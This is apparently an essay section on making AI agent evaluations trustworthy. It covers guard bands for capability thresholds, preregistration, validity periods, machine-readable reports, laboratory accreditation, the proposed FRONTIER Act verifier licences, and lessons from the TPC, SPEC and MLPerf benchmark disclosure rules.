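In tests for dangerous capabilities, missing one is the worse error, so the margin belongs below the ceiling. A model with a real success rate of 63% would pass about 29% of the time under simple acceptance, but only about 0.5% of the time with the guard band of 3.6 points. If a framework has the developer act only after a test has clearly shown that a model is over the ceiling, it works like the speeding rule. With the same margin above the ceiling, the developer would act only at a measured rate of 65.6% or higher, and would fail to act on a model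 with a real rate of 65% about 63% of the time.

This caution causes false alarms. A model with a real rate of 58%, well below the ceiling, would fail about 41% of the time. The developer could then accept the extra precautions or pay for a more precise evaluation. Running 20 trials per task would reduce the uncertainty to ± 2.4 points and raise the acceptance limit to 59.6%. A score of 60.0% would still be too high to pass, so the evaluator would also have to measure the effects of memory and server load more precisely.

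If several evaluators test models under the same framework, each with its own uncertainty, the same score could pass with one evaluator but not another. ILAC explains that the World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this by calculating a fixed margin from the largest uncertainty it accepts from any laboratory, so every laboratory applies the same limit. A safety framework could set its margin the same way.

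A guard band protects only against the uncertainty included in it. If the ceiling applies to similar tasks in general, the uncertainty is ± 8.7 points and the acceptance limit drops to 53.3%. If it applies to what a determined attacker could achieve with a better harness and 50 million tokens, no margin around this score is enough, and the evaluator has to test under those conditions.

### Fixing the plan before the first trial

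The same score can pass with one guard band and fail with another, so ILAC expects the laboratory and the customer to agree on the rule before the measurement. Otherwise, a developer who sees a score of 60.0% could choose a guard band of 1.9 points to make it pass.

*Preregistration* extends this to the rest of the plan. To prevent selective reporting, *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes that evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, write a project plan and register it before running anything. They may depart from the plan later if they document and justify the change. Carro and colleagues complain that recent system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about why the developer chose the reported benchmarks, or whether it ran others and left them out.

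For Model M, the plan would fix the harness, the number of trials, the treatment of crashed trials and the decision rule. It would list all 92 tasks, so the removal of three would appear as a deviation with a reason. Calibration laboratories need such a plan less, because they mostly follow published procedures that leave them few choices. But an evaluator with three harnesses and twenty prompts could pick the combination that suits the customer.

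Preregistration is easy to abuse, since an evaluator can run the test privately, look at the score and then register the plan. Carro and colleagues apply their protocol to six use cases, which is good evidence that people can follow it but doesn't show that the resulting evaluations are more accurate.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes a stricter document, the *projectibility declaration*, for people who want to apply a result beyond the cases tested. The evaluator completes it before opening the final test data, stating the claim, the conditions, the period, the differences that could defeat the claim, and the results that would count for or against it.

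The worked example, with constructed numbers, is a law firm whose lawyers review legal memos drafted by an AI application. The firm accepts serious defects in up to 3% of the reviewed memos, and tests each kind of request on 200 cases:

| Claim | Defective memos | 95% bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clauses, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
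| Reasonable notice | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Any of these with a later version of the application | Not tested | None | Unresolved |

The "unresolved" verdict is useful because it stops people from treating a lack of evidence as a pass. The claim that Model M is below 62% is likewise unresolved, because its interval of 56.4% to 63.6% includes 62%.

A declaration could also state how well the evaluator tested each condition. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimal package for reproducible evaluations that includes fixed versions, logs, types of failure, statistics on the worst results and a map of the *boundary conditions* tested. These conditions are criteria for how well an AI system models its environment, rather than settings such as a memory limit. The survey rates how directly a benchmark tests each criterion on a scale of strong,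 medium, weak or not tested, and the same scale would suit settings too.

In the sample report, the network policy would get a strong rating. The memory range would get a weak one, because the laboratory ran the tasks at only one setting and relied on another organisation's experiment for the rest of the range. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) describes a study that would provide better evidence, in which the evaluator tests the same agent across a list of conditions declared in advance. Here, that would mean running the agent with one, two and three times the recommended memory.

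### How long a result stays valid

A calibration certificate describes the item on the day of the calibration. If somebody drops a 1 kg weight a week later, everything on the certificate is still true, but the owner can no longer rely on it. When to calibrate again is a separate decision. ISO/IEC 17025 does not allow the laboratory to recommend an interval on the certificate unless the customer has agreed, and the owner usually knows more than the laboratory does about how the weight will be used. ILAC notes that some owners track the calibration results for each model of instrument and adjust the intervals so that a chosen percentage of the instruments pass.

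Intervals suit instruments that drift gradually. Agents mostly change in jumps, when somebody releases an update, so particular events should prompt a rerun:

- Model: a new snapshot, provider or numerical precision, a different reasoning effort, new safeguards, or a different substitute model.
- Harness: changes to its instructions, context handling, output limits, retries or stopping rules.
- Tools: an added or removed tool, a change in a tool's description or permissions, a new container image, or a newer copy of the package server.
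- Signs of trouble: a reference model outside its limits, published solutions to the tasks, or an incident that contradicts the result.

After an update, the evaluator has to recheck only the parts of the argument that the update affects, as *When benchmark inferences do not compose* points out, and the task definitions and scoring rules often remain usable. For example, after correcting a faulty grader, the evaluator can regrade the saved files without running new trials.

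A small rerun is a weak check that nothing has changed. The score from one new trial on each of the 89 tasks has a standard uncertainty of 3.4 points from trial variation alone. The difference between that score and the original 60.0% has an expanded uncertainty of about 7.3 points, so a real drop of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

Hosted models can change without an announcement, so a customer who relies on one should probably also agree on regular full reruns, such as every three months. If the provider won't keep a version fixed or explain what changed, the customer has to accept a narrower claim about how the service performed on the dates it was tested.

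### Machine-readable and confidential parts

Calibration laboratories are starting to issue certificates that software can read. Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, has led the development of the *digital calibration certificate*, an XML file. One part contains administrative data, such as the laboratory, the customer and the item. Another contains the results, with separate fields for the value, unit, uncertainty and coverage factor, and for influence conditions such as temperature. The file can also include comments and a copy of the ordinary certificate for people to read. The laboratory can sign the file digitally, and the customer's software can import a correction without anybody retyping it.

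The sample report would fit this structure well, with an extra field for whether each condition was assumed, enforced or observed. A leaderboard could then flag two scores obtained under different network policies, or leave them unranked. *Every Eval Ever* leaves most of its fields optional, but a format for new reports could require the memory limit, network policy, number of trials and uncertainty. Software can check only that the fields are filled in, so an evaluator could still enter "4 GB, enforced" for a machine that had 2 GB.

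A structured file also makes it easier to publish some parts and restrict others. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes three tiers of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. A small panel would review in confidence any material that the researchers can't release. Precedents include the ethics boards that review patients' data and the teams that examine software vulnerabilities before publication. Every paper would still need a public scope statement giving the system version, test environment, components in use and uncertainty. A claim without a proper scope statement would count as "scope-limited" in any tier.

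For Model M, both pages of the report could be public, while only the panel or another evaluator would see the tasks and transcripts. The public file would include a fingerprint of the complete log, so that reviewers could confirm that the log they received is the one behind the 60.0% and that nobody has edited it since.

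## Accrediting the organisations that run evaluations

Even with an unaltered log, the customer has to trust that the laboratory blocked the network and that ± 3.6 points is a reasonable uncertainty. Few customers could check either claim themselves. For calibration certificates, an outside body does this checking for them through *accreditation*, the formal recognition that a laboratory is competent to do particular tests or calibrations.

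### How a laboratory gets accredited

The laboratory applies to an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, with a list of the work it wants recognised. The body sends assessors who know the technical field. According to *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a guide from the accreditation body IAS, they evaluate the laboratory's management and its technical competence, including staff, methods, equipment, traceability and the validity of results. For gauge blocks, they might follow an old certificate back to the raw readings, then watch a technician calibrate a block. The laboratory has to correct any serious faults before it is accredited. Assessors return at intervals, and ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, limits a full assessment cycle to five years.

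Accreditation covers only a stated *scope*. The American body A2LA issued one such document, *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), to a laboratory near Barcelona. It is eight pages long and expires in June 2028. Each line names a type of test, such as injecting electrical interference into a car component's cables, and the standard method for it. Customers receive accredited reports only for work within the scope, as KOLAS's *Testing Laboratories* explains for Korea's national scheme.

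A calibration laboratory's scope also states the smallest uncertainty the laboratory may claim, called its *calibration and measurement capability*. If this is 60 nm for 50 mm gauge blocks, the laboratory can issue a certificate with ± 69 nm, as in EA's example, but not one with ± 40 nm. This limit comes from an uncertainty budget that the assessors have examined.

An entry in the scope of accreditation for Model M's evaluator could be "success rates on 89 software repair tasks, smallest expanded uncertainty 1.9 points". The 1.9 points are the part of the uncertainty that extra trials can't remove. An evaluator with this entry would be outside its scope if it ran 500 trials per task, counted only the variation between them and published ± 0.3 points. The entry would be harder to maintain than one for gauge blocks, since the next model might come from a less stable online service.

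### Recognition in other countries

Accreditation bodies assess one another. A team from several countries visits a body and checks it against ISO/IEC 17011. If the body passes, the others accept its accreditations as equivalent to their own. Until the end of 2025, ILAC ran this system for laboratories and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran a similar one for organisations that certify products and management systems. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) replaced both organisations and combined their systems into a single recognition arrangement. Existing accreditations remain valid during the change, and regional groups still support the peer evaluations. ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* dates the vote for the merger to 2019.

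Korea joined the laboratory arrangement in 2000. Kwon writes in *Kukpyowon Begins Evaluation for International Validity Certification of Domestic Test Reports* that by 2021, 104 countries recognised reports from Korea's accredited laboratories. If agent evaluations came under the same system, a developer could show a Korean laboratory's report to a Canadian regulator, who would have less reason to repeat the test. Scores from the two countries still might not be comparable, because competent laboratories can use different harnesses.

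### What assessors could and could not catch

An assessor who picked one of the affected environments would probably have found the open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations within minutes, by asking staff how they knew the network was closed and watching them try to open a web page from inside the container. But a visit covers only a sample of the laboratory's work, so the assessor might not have picked one.

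Assessors could also question the uncertainty budget. If it contains a guess, such as the figure for serving variation in Model M's budget, they could ask whether past repeats on different days support it. They could also check how the laboratory did in proficiency testing. A reader who sees only the report cannot make these checks.

Accreditation gives much less protection against a bad test. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate methods it has developed or modified, which includes showing that they suit their intended use. For a standard method, the laboratory only has to verify that it can perform it properly. If an accreditor treated a popular benchmark as a standard method, a laboratory could run it correctly and still publish invalid results. A competent laboratory following τ-bench's instructions would have reproduced the 38% success rate of the agent that did nothing. Accreditors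 could reduce this risk by requiring every method to include runs with known solutions and with idle agents. These checks would still not establish whether repairing these 89 bugs is a good measure of coding ability.

### Accredited AI tests so far

The clearest use of ISO/IEC 17025 for AI is in Korea. In 2024 a research institute at Dong-Eui University in Busan, already accredited by KOLAS, added ISO/IEC TS 4213 to the scope of its accreditation, according to Asia Economy's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*. ISO/IEC TS 4213 sets out how to assess machine-learning classifiers, which sort things such as images into categories. The institute was the first in the country's southeast to offer accredited reports for an international AI standard, which suggests that laboratories elsewhere in Korea were already doing so.

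Accrediting a laboratory to test classifiers is much easier than accrediting one to test agents. To test a classifier, the laboratory shows it a fixed set of labelled images and scores its answers with an agreed formula. An agent, by contrast, may install packages, run out of memory partway through a task or find the answers online.

Singapore has gone further in accrediting firms that test generative AI, but outside ISO/IEC 17025. On 14 October 2026 it announced the first five firms in its AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The firms had to pass technical, operational and financial evaluations, Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*. The programme belongs to the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator. According to its *AI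 Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks each testing service a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the regulator's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Accreditation lasts 12 months and applies to a documented scope of risks. The foundation warns that it does not guarantee the safety of the systems the firms test, and that a test does not cover later changes to a system.

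The regulator launched a second starter kit, for agents, on the same day. It tells testers to examine what the agent did throughout a task as well as its final output. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), the five firms are recognised only for specific competencies. The article doesn't list those competencies, so it is unclear whether any firm's recognition covers agents. The national accreditation body has a separate AI programme, described in Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025), which covers the standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An organisation could meet that standard without anyone measuring how well its agent works.

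France's national metrology institute, LNE, had evaluated over 1,000 AI systems by 2024, in fields such as medicine, defence and farming, according to DirectIndustry e-Magazine's *Evaluating AI*. One of its facilities projects scenes around a robot and tracks the robot's movements to see whether it keeps a safe distance. The article doesn't mention any accreditation for these tests. A head of testing at LNE said that test standards specify the criteria for household appliances, but that no such standards existed yet for AI.

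Britain is still preparing. In September 2025 the government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance. It began with a consortium to work on a code of ethics and a skills framework, and aimed at professional certification for people who do assurance work. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) covers accredited organisations' use of AI in their own work, rather than AI assurance, and adds no new requirements.

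The missing standards are slowly appearing. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), came out in November 2025. It covers how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI and adds tests for data quality and model performance. ETRI, the Korean research institute that led the work, says it took more than five years, so it began before ChatGPT existed. Agents and tool use don't appear in any of the document's headings. Testers choose their techniques according to the risks, which is sensible but gives an assessor less to check than a fixed procedure would.

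Part 3 describes formal proofs, simulation and other analysis that complements testing. The committee withdrew its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), after a vote in the autumn of 2025 and had not published it by the following April. Part 7 is about red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Part 8 could be the most useful for evaluators. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes it as a proposal for standardised benchmarking and red teaming that would make results more reproducible and comparable. But ISO/IEC describes Part 8's subject as systems that take in and produce text, so it may not cover memory limits or package servers in much detail.

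### Licences for frontier-model verifiers

In the United States, the most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026. It would create licensed *independent verification organisations* to assess the largest AI developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the threshold as revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI, which would presumably have to hire a verifier, supports the bill. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no progress since the bill was introduced and referred to committees on the same day.

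*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require an applicant for a verifier's licence to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to submit a plan. The plan would cover its benchmarks, metrics and methods, its staff's technical qualifications, and how it would keep the methods up to date. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences and would have to revoke one if the verifier departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

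| | ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | Singapore's programme | Proposed US licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Accreditation body | AI Verify Foundation | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| What the applicant must show | Competence in each listed test or calibration | Competence in the services it claims, track record, sound finances | Adequate methods, qualified staff, independence from the AI industry |
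| What it covers | Listed tests or calibrations | Documented scope of AI testing | Judging whether a developer's precautions are adequate |
| Renewal or review | Full cycle of at most five years | Every 12 months | Revocation on stated grounds |

At least every six months, the verifier would report the scope, period, materials and methods of its assessment, and any limits on its access. Its responsible officer would certify that the report was accurate and that the verifier was qualified. If new information invalidated an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have seven days to submit a supplementary report. The government could order a further assessment to reproduce the findings.

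Most of this would fit clause 7.8 of ISO/IEC 17025, but the bill's list of contents includes neither measurement uncertainty nor test conditions. The regulations could add them, since the bill lets the Under Secretary set the minimum requirements for assessments. A bigger difference is that the verifier has to judge whether precautions are adequate for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under clause 7.8, that judgement is an opinion, and agent scores would be only part of the evidence for it.

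### Is it too early?

Buyers have reason to want accreditation soon. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that businesses struggle to identify a capable AI testing firm because there is no clear definition of a qualified one. Early accreditation would also produce assessors experienced in AI tests, whose findings would show which parts of ISO/IEC 17025 don't fit those tests.

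Sceptics can reply that nobody should certify organisations' skill at running evaluations while evaluation methods are still unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that, despite much research and guidance, it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. An accreditation mark might hide this difficulty from customers. Singapore's warnings about what its scheme covers partly address the problem, but only for customers who read them.

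Accreditation can also be too slow. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 42119 took five years, and in that time AI went from completing sentences to breaking into simulated networks. For fast-moving fields, accreditors already use a *flexible scope*, which lets a laboratory add or change methods within set limits without asking the accreditor first. Assessors then examine how the laboratory validates new methods. This would suit agent evaluations better than a list of named benchmarks, but it requires assessors who can tell good validation from bad. Such people are scarce, and many already work for the evaluators or the developers.

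A related worry is that official methods would outlive their usefulness. Once a scope or a contract names a benchmark, laboratories have a reason to keep running it even after every model scores 98%. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that the bill doesn't write any testing method into law. The bill would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods and let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate. NIST is also avoiding a single fixed method. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how an organisation can put together its own assessment from a set of tests and tools, though customised assessments are harder to compare.

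The case for competition seems weaker than its supporters suggest. The newsletter Policy Gradients traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which licensed private regulators compete to meet goals set by the government. The newsletter argues that developers would avoid verifiers known for slow or incompetent work. But developers might also avoid strict ones. Someone who buys a gauge block calibration usually wants the right answer, because a wrong one leads to parts that don't fit. A developer benefits even from a mistaken favourable verdict, at least until something goes wrong. And because catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier could keep a clean record for years. The government's power to order repeat assessments is probably a better safeguard, provided the government uses it before anything goes wrong.

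Accreditation could hurt small evaluators most. A university group or a five-person non-profit may do excellent work without a quality manager, written procedures for everything, or time for an assessor's visit. Singapore charges no fees, which helps, but such a group could still find its financial and operational criteria hard to meet. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier subcontract specialised work, though the subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The bill would also require a yearly government study of the market, including barriers to entry.

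Voluntary accreditation for a narrow scope would be a sensible start. Closing a network, saving complete logs, repeating trials and calculating an uncertainty are skills that will outlast any particular benchmark, and an assessor can watch someone perform them. Requiring accreditation for all published evaluations would be a mistake, because outsiders with no official status found many of the faults described earlier, including those in τ-bench.

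### Disclosure rules for computer benchmarks

Computer makers had a similar problem with speed tests in the 1980s, and they solved part of it without ISO/IEC 17025. Companies that sold database systems often quoted results from a benchmark called TP1, which was based on an earlier banking test but typically left out the network and the delays of real users. The results looked impressive but were hard to compare. In 1988 a group of companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to write stricter rules.

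A TPC result needs a *full disclosure report*, which describes the hardware, software, settings and price in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For the TPC's classic benchmarks, an auditor certified by the council checks the result before publication, and competitors can challenge it afterwards. The company that runs the test pays the auditor, so the auditor has the same conflict of interest as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. However, competitors have a strong motive to look for mistakes.

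The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), also founded in 1988, relies on detailed *run rules* and committee review. For its processor benchmark, testers must publish a "base" score, for which they compile all programs written in a given language with the same settings. They may add a "peak" score with settings tuned for each program. Agent evaluators could copy this approach instead of choosing between identical and best settings. For its server power benchmark, SPEC requires the instrument that measures electricity to have a calibration from the past year that is traceable to a national metrology institute.

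MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for AI hardware, relies on peer review. Companies submit their code and logs, and the other participants examine them for several weeks before publication. In the "closed" division everyone uses an equivalent model, while the "open" division allows more changes. For training speed, reviewers also check how quickly the model learned against runs of a reference version, because a submission that needs suspiciously few passes through the data may not be doing the same work. A reference agent would play a similar role in agent evaluations.

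The evidence that these rules worked comes mostly from individual cases. In 1993 a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database mainly to raise its TPC score. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, and the council then banned such "benchmark specials". In 2009 the council fined Oracle $10,000 for advertising a comparison without a published result to support it. The fine was tiny for a company of Oracle's size, though the publicity may have hurt more.

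SPEC's largest known violation involved an Intel compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program. The compiler used advance knowledge of one test program to speed it up in a way that would rarely help other software. In early 2024 SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as breaking its rules, after reviewers had let such results through for about two years. SPEC could identify the affected results because every report named the compiler version. Someone who discovered a similar fault in an agent harness today would have trouble identifying the affected scores, because so many are published without the harness version.

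These cases show that disclosure and review can expose bad results, but not how many bad results the rules prevented or how many remain undiscovered. A TPC test with an audit is also expensive, and most results have come from large companies. And speed is easier to judge than an agent's work, because time has an agreed unit of measurement.

SPEC and the TPC can enforce their rules partly because they control the use of their benchmarks' names in published claims. The maintainers of a free benchmark for agents have less power over people who download it, but they control the official leaderboard. They could refuse any entry that doesn't state its memory limit, network policy, number of trials and harness version, and they could let other entrants inspect the logs before a score appears.
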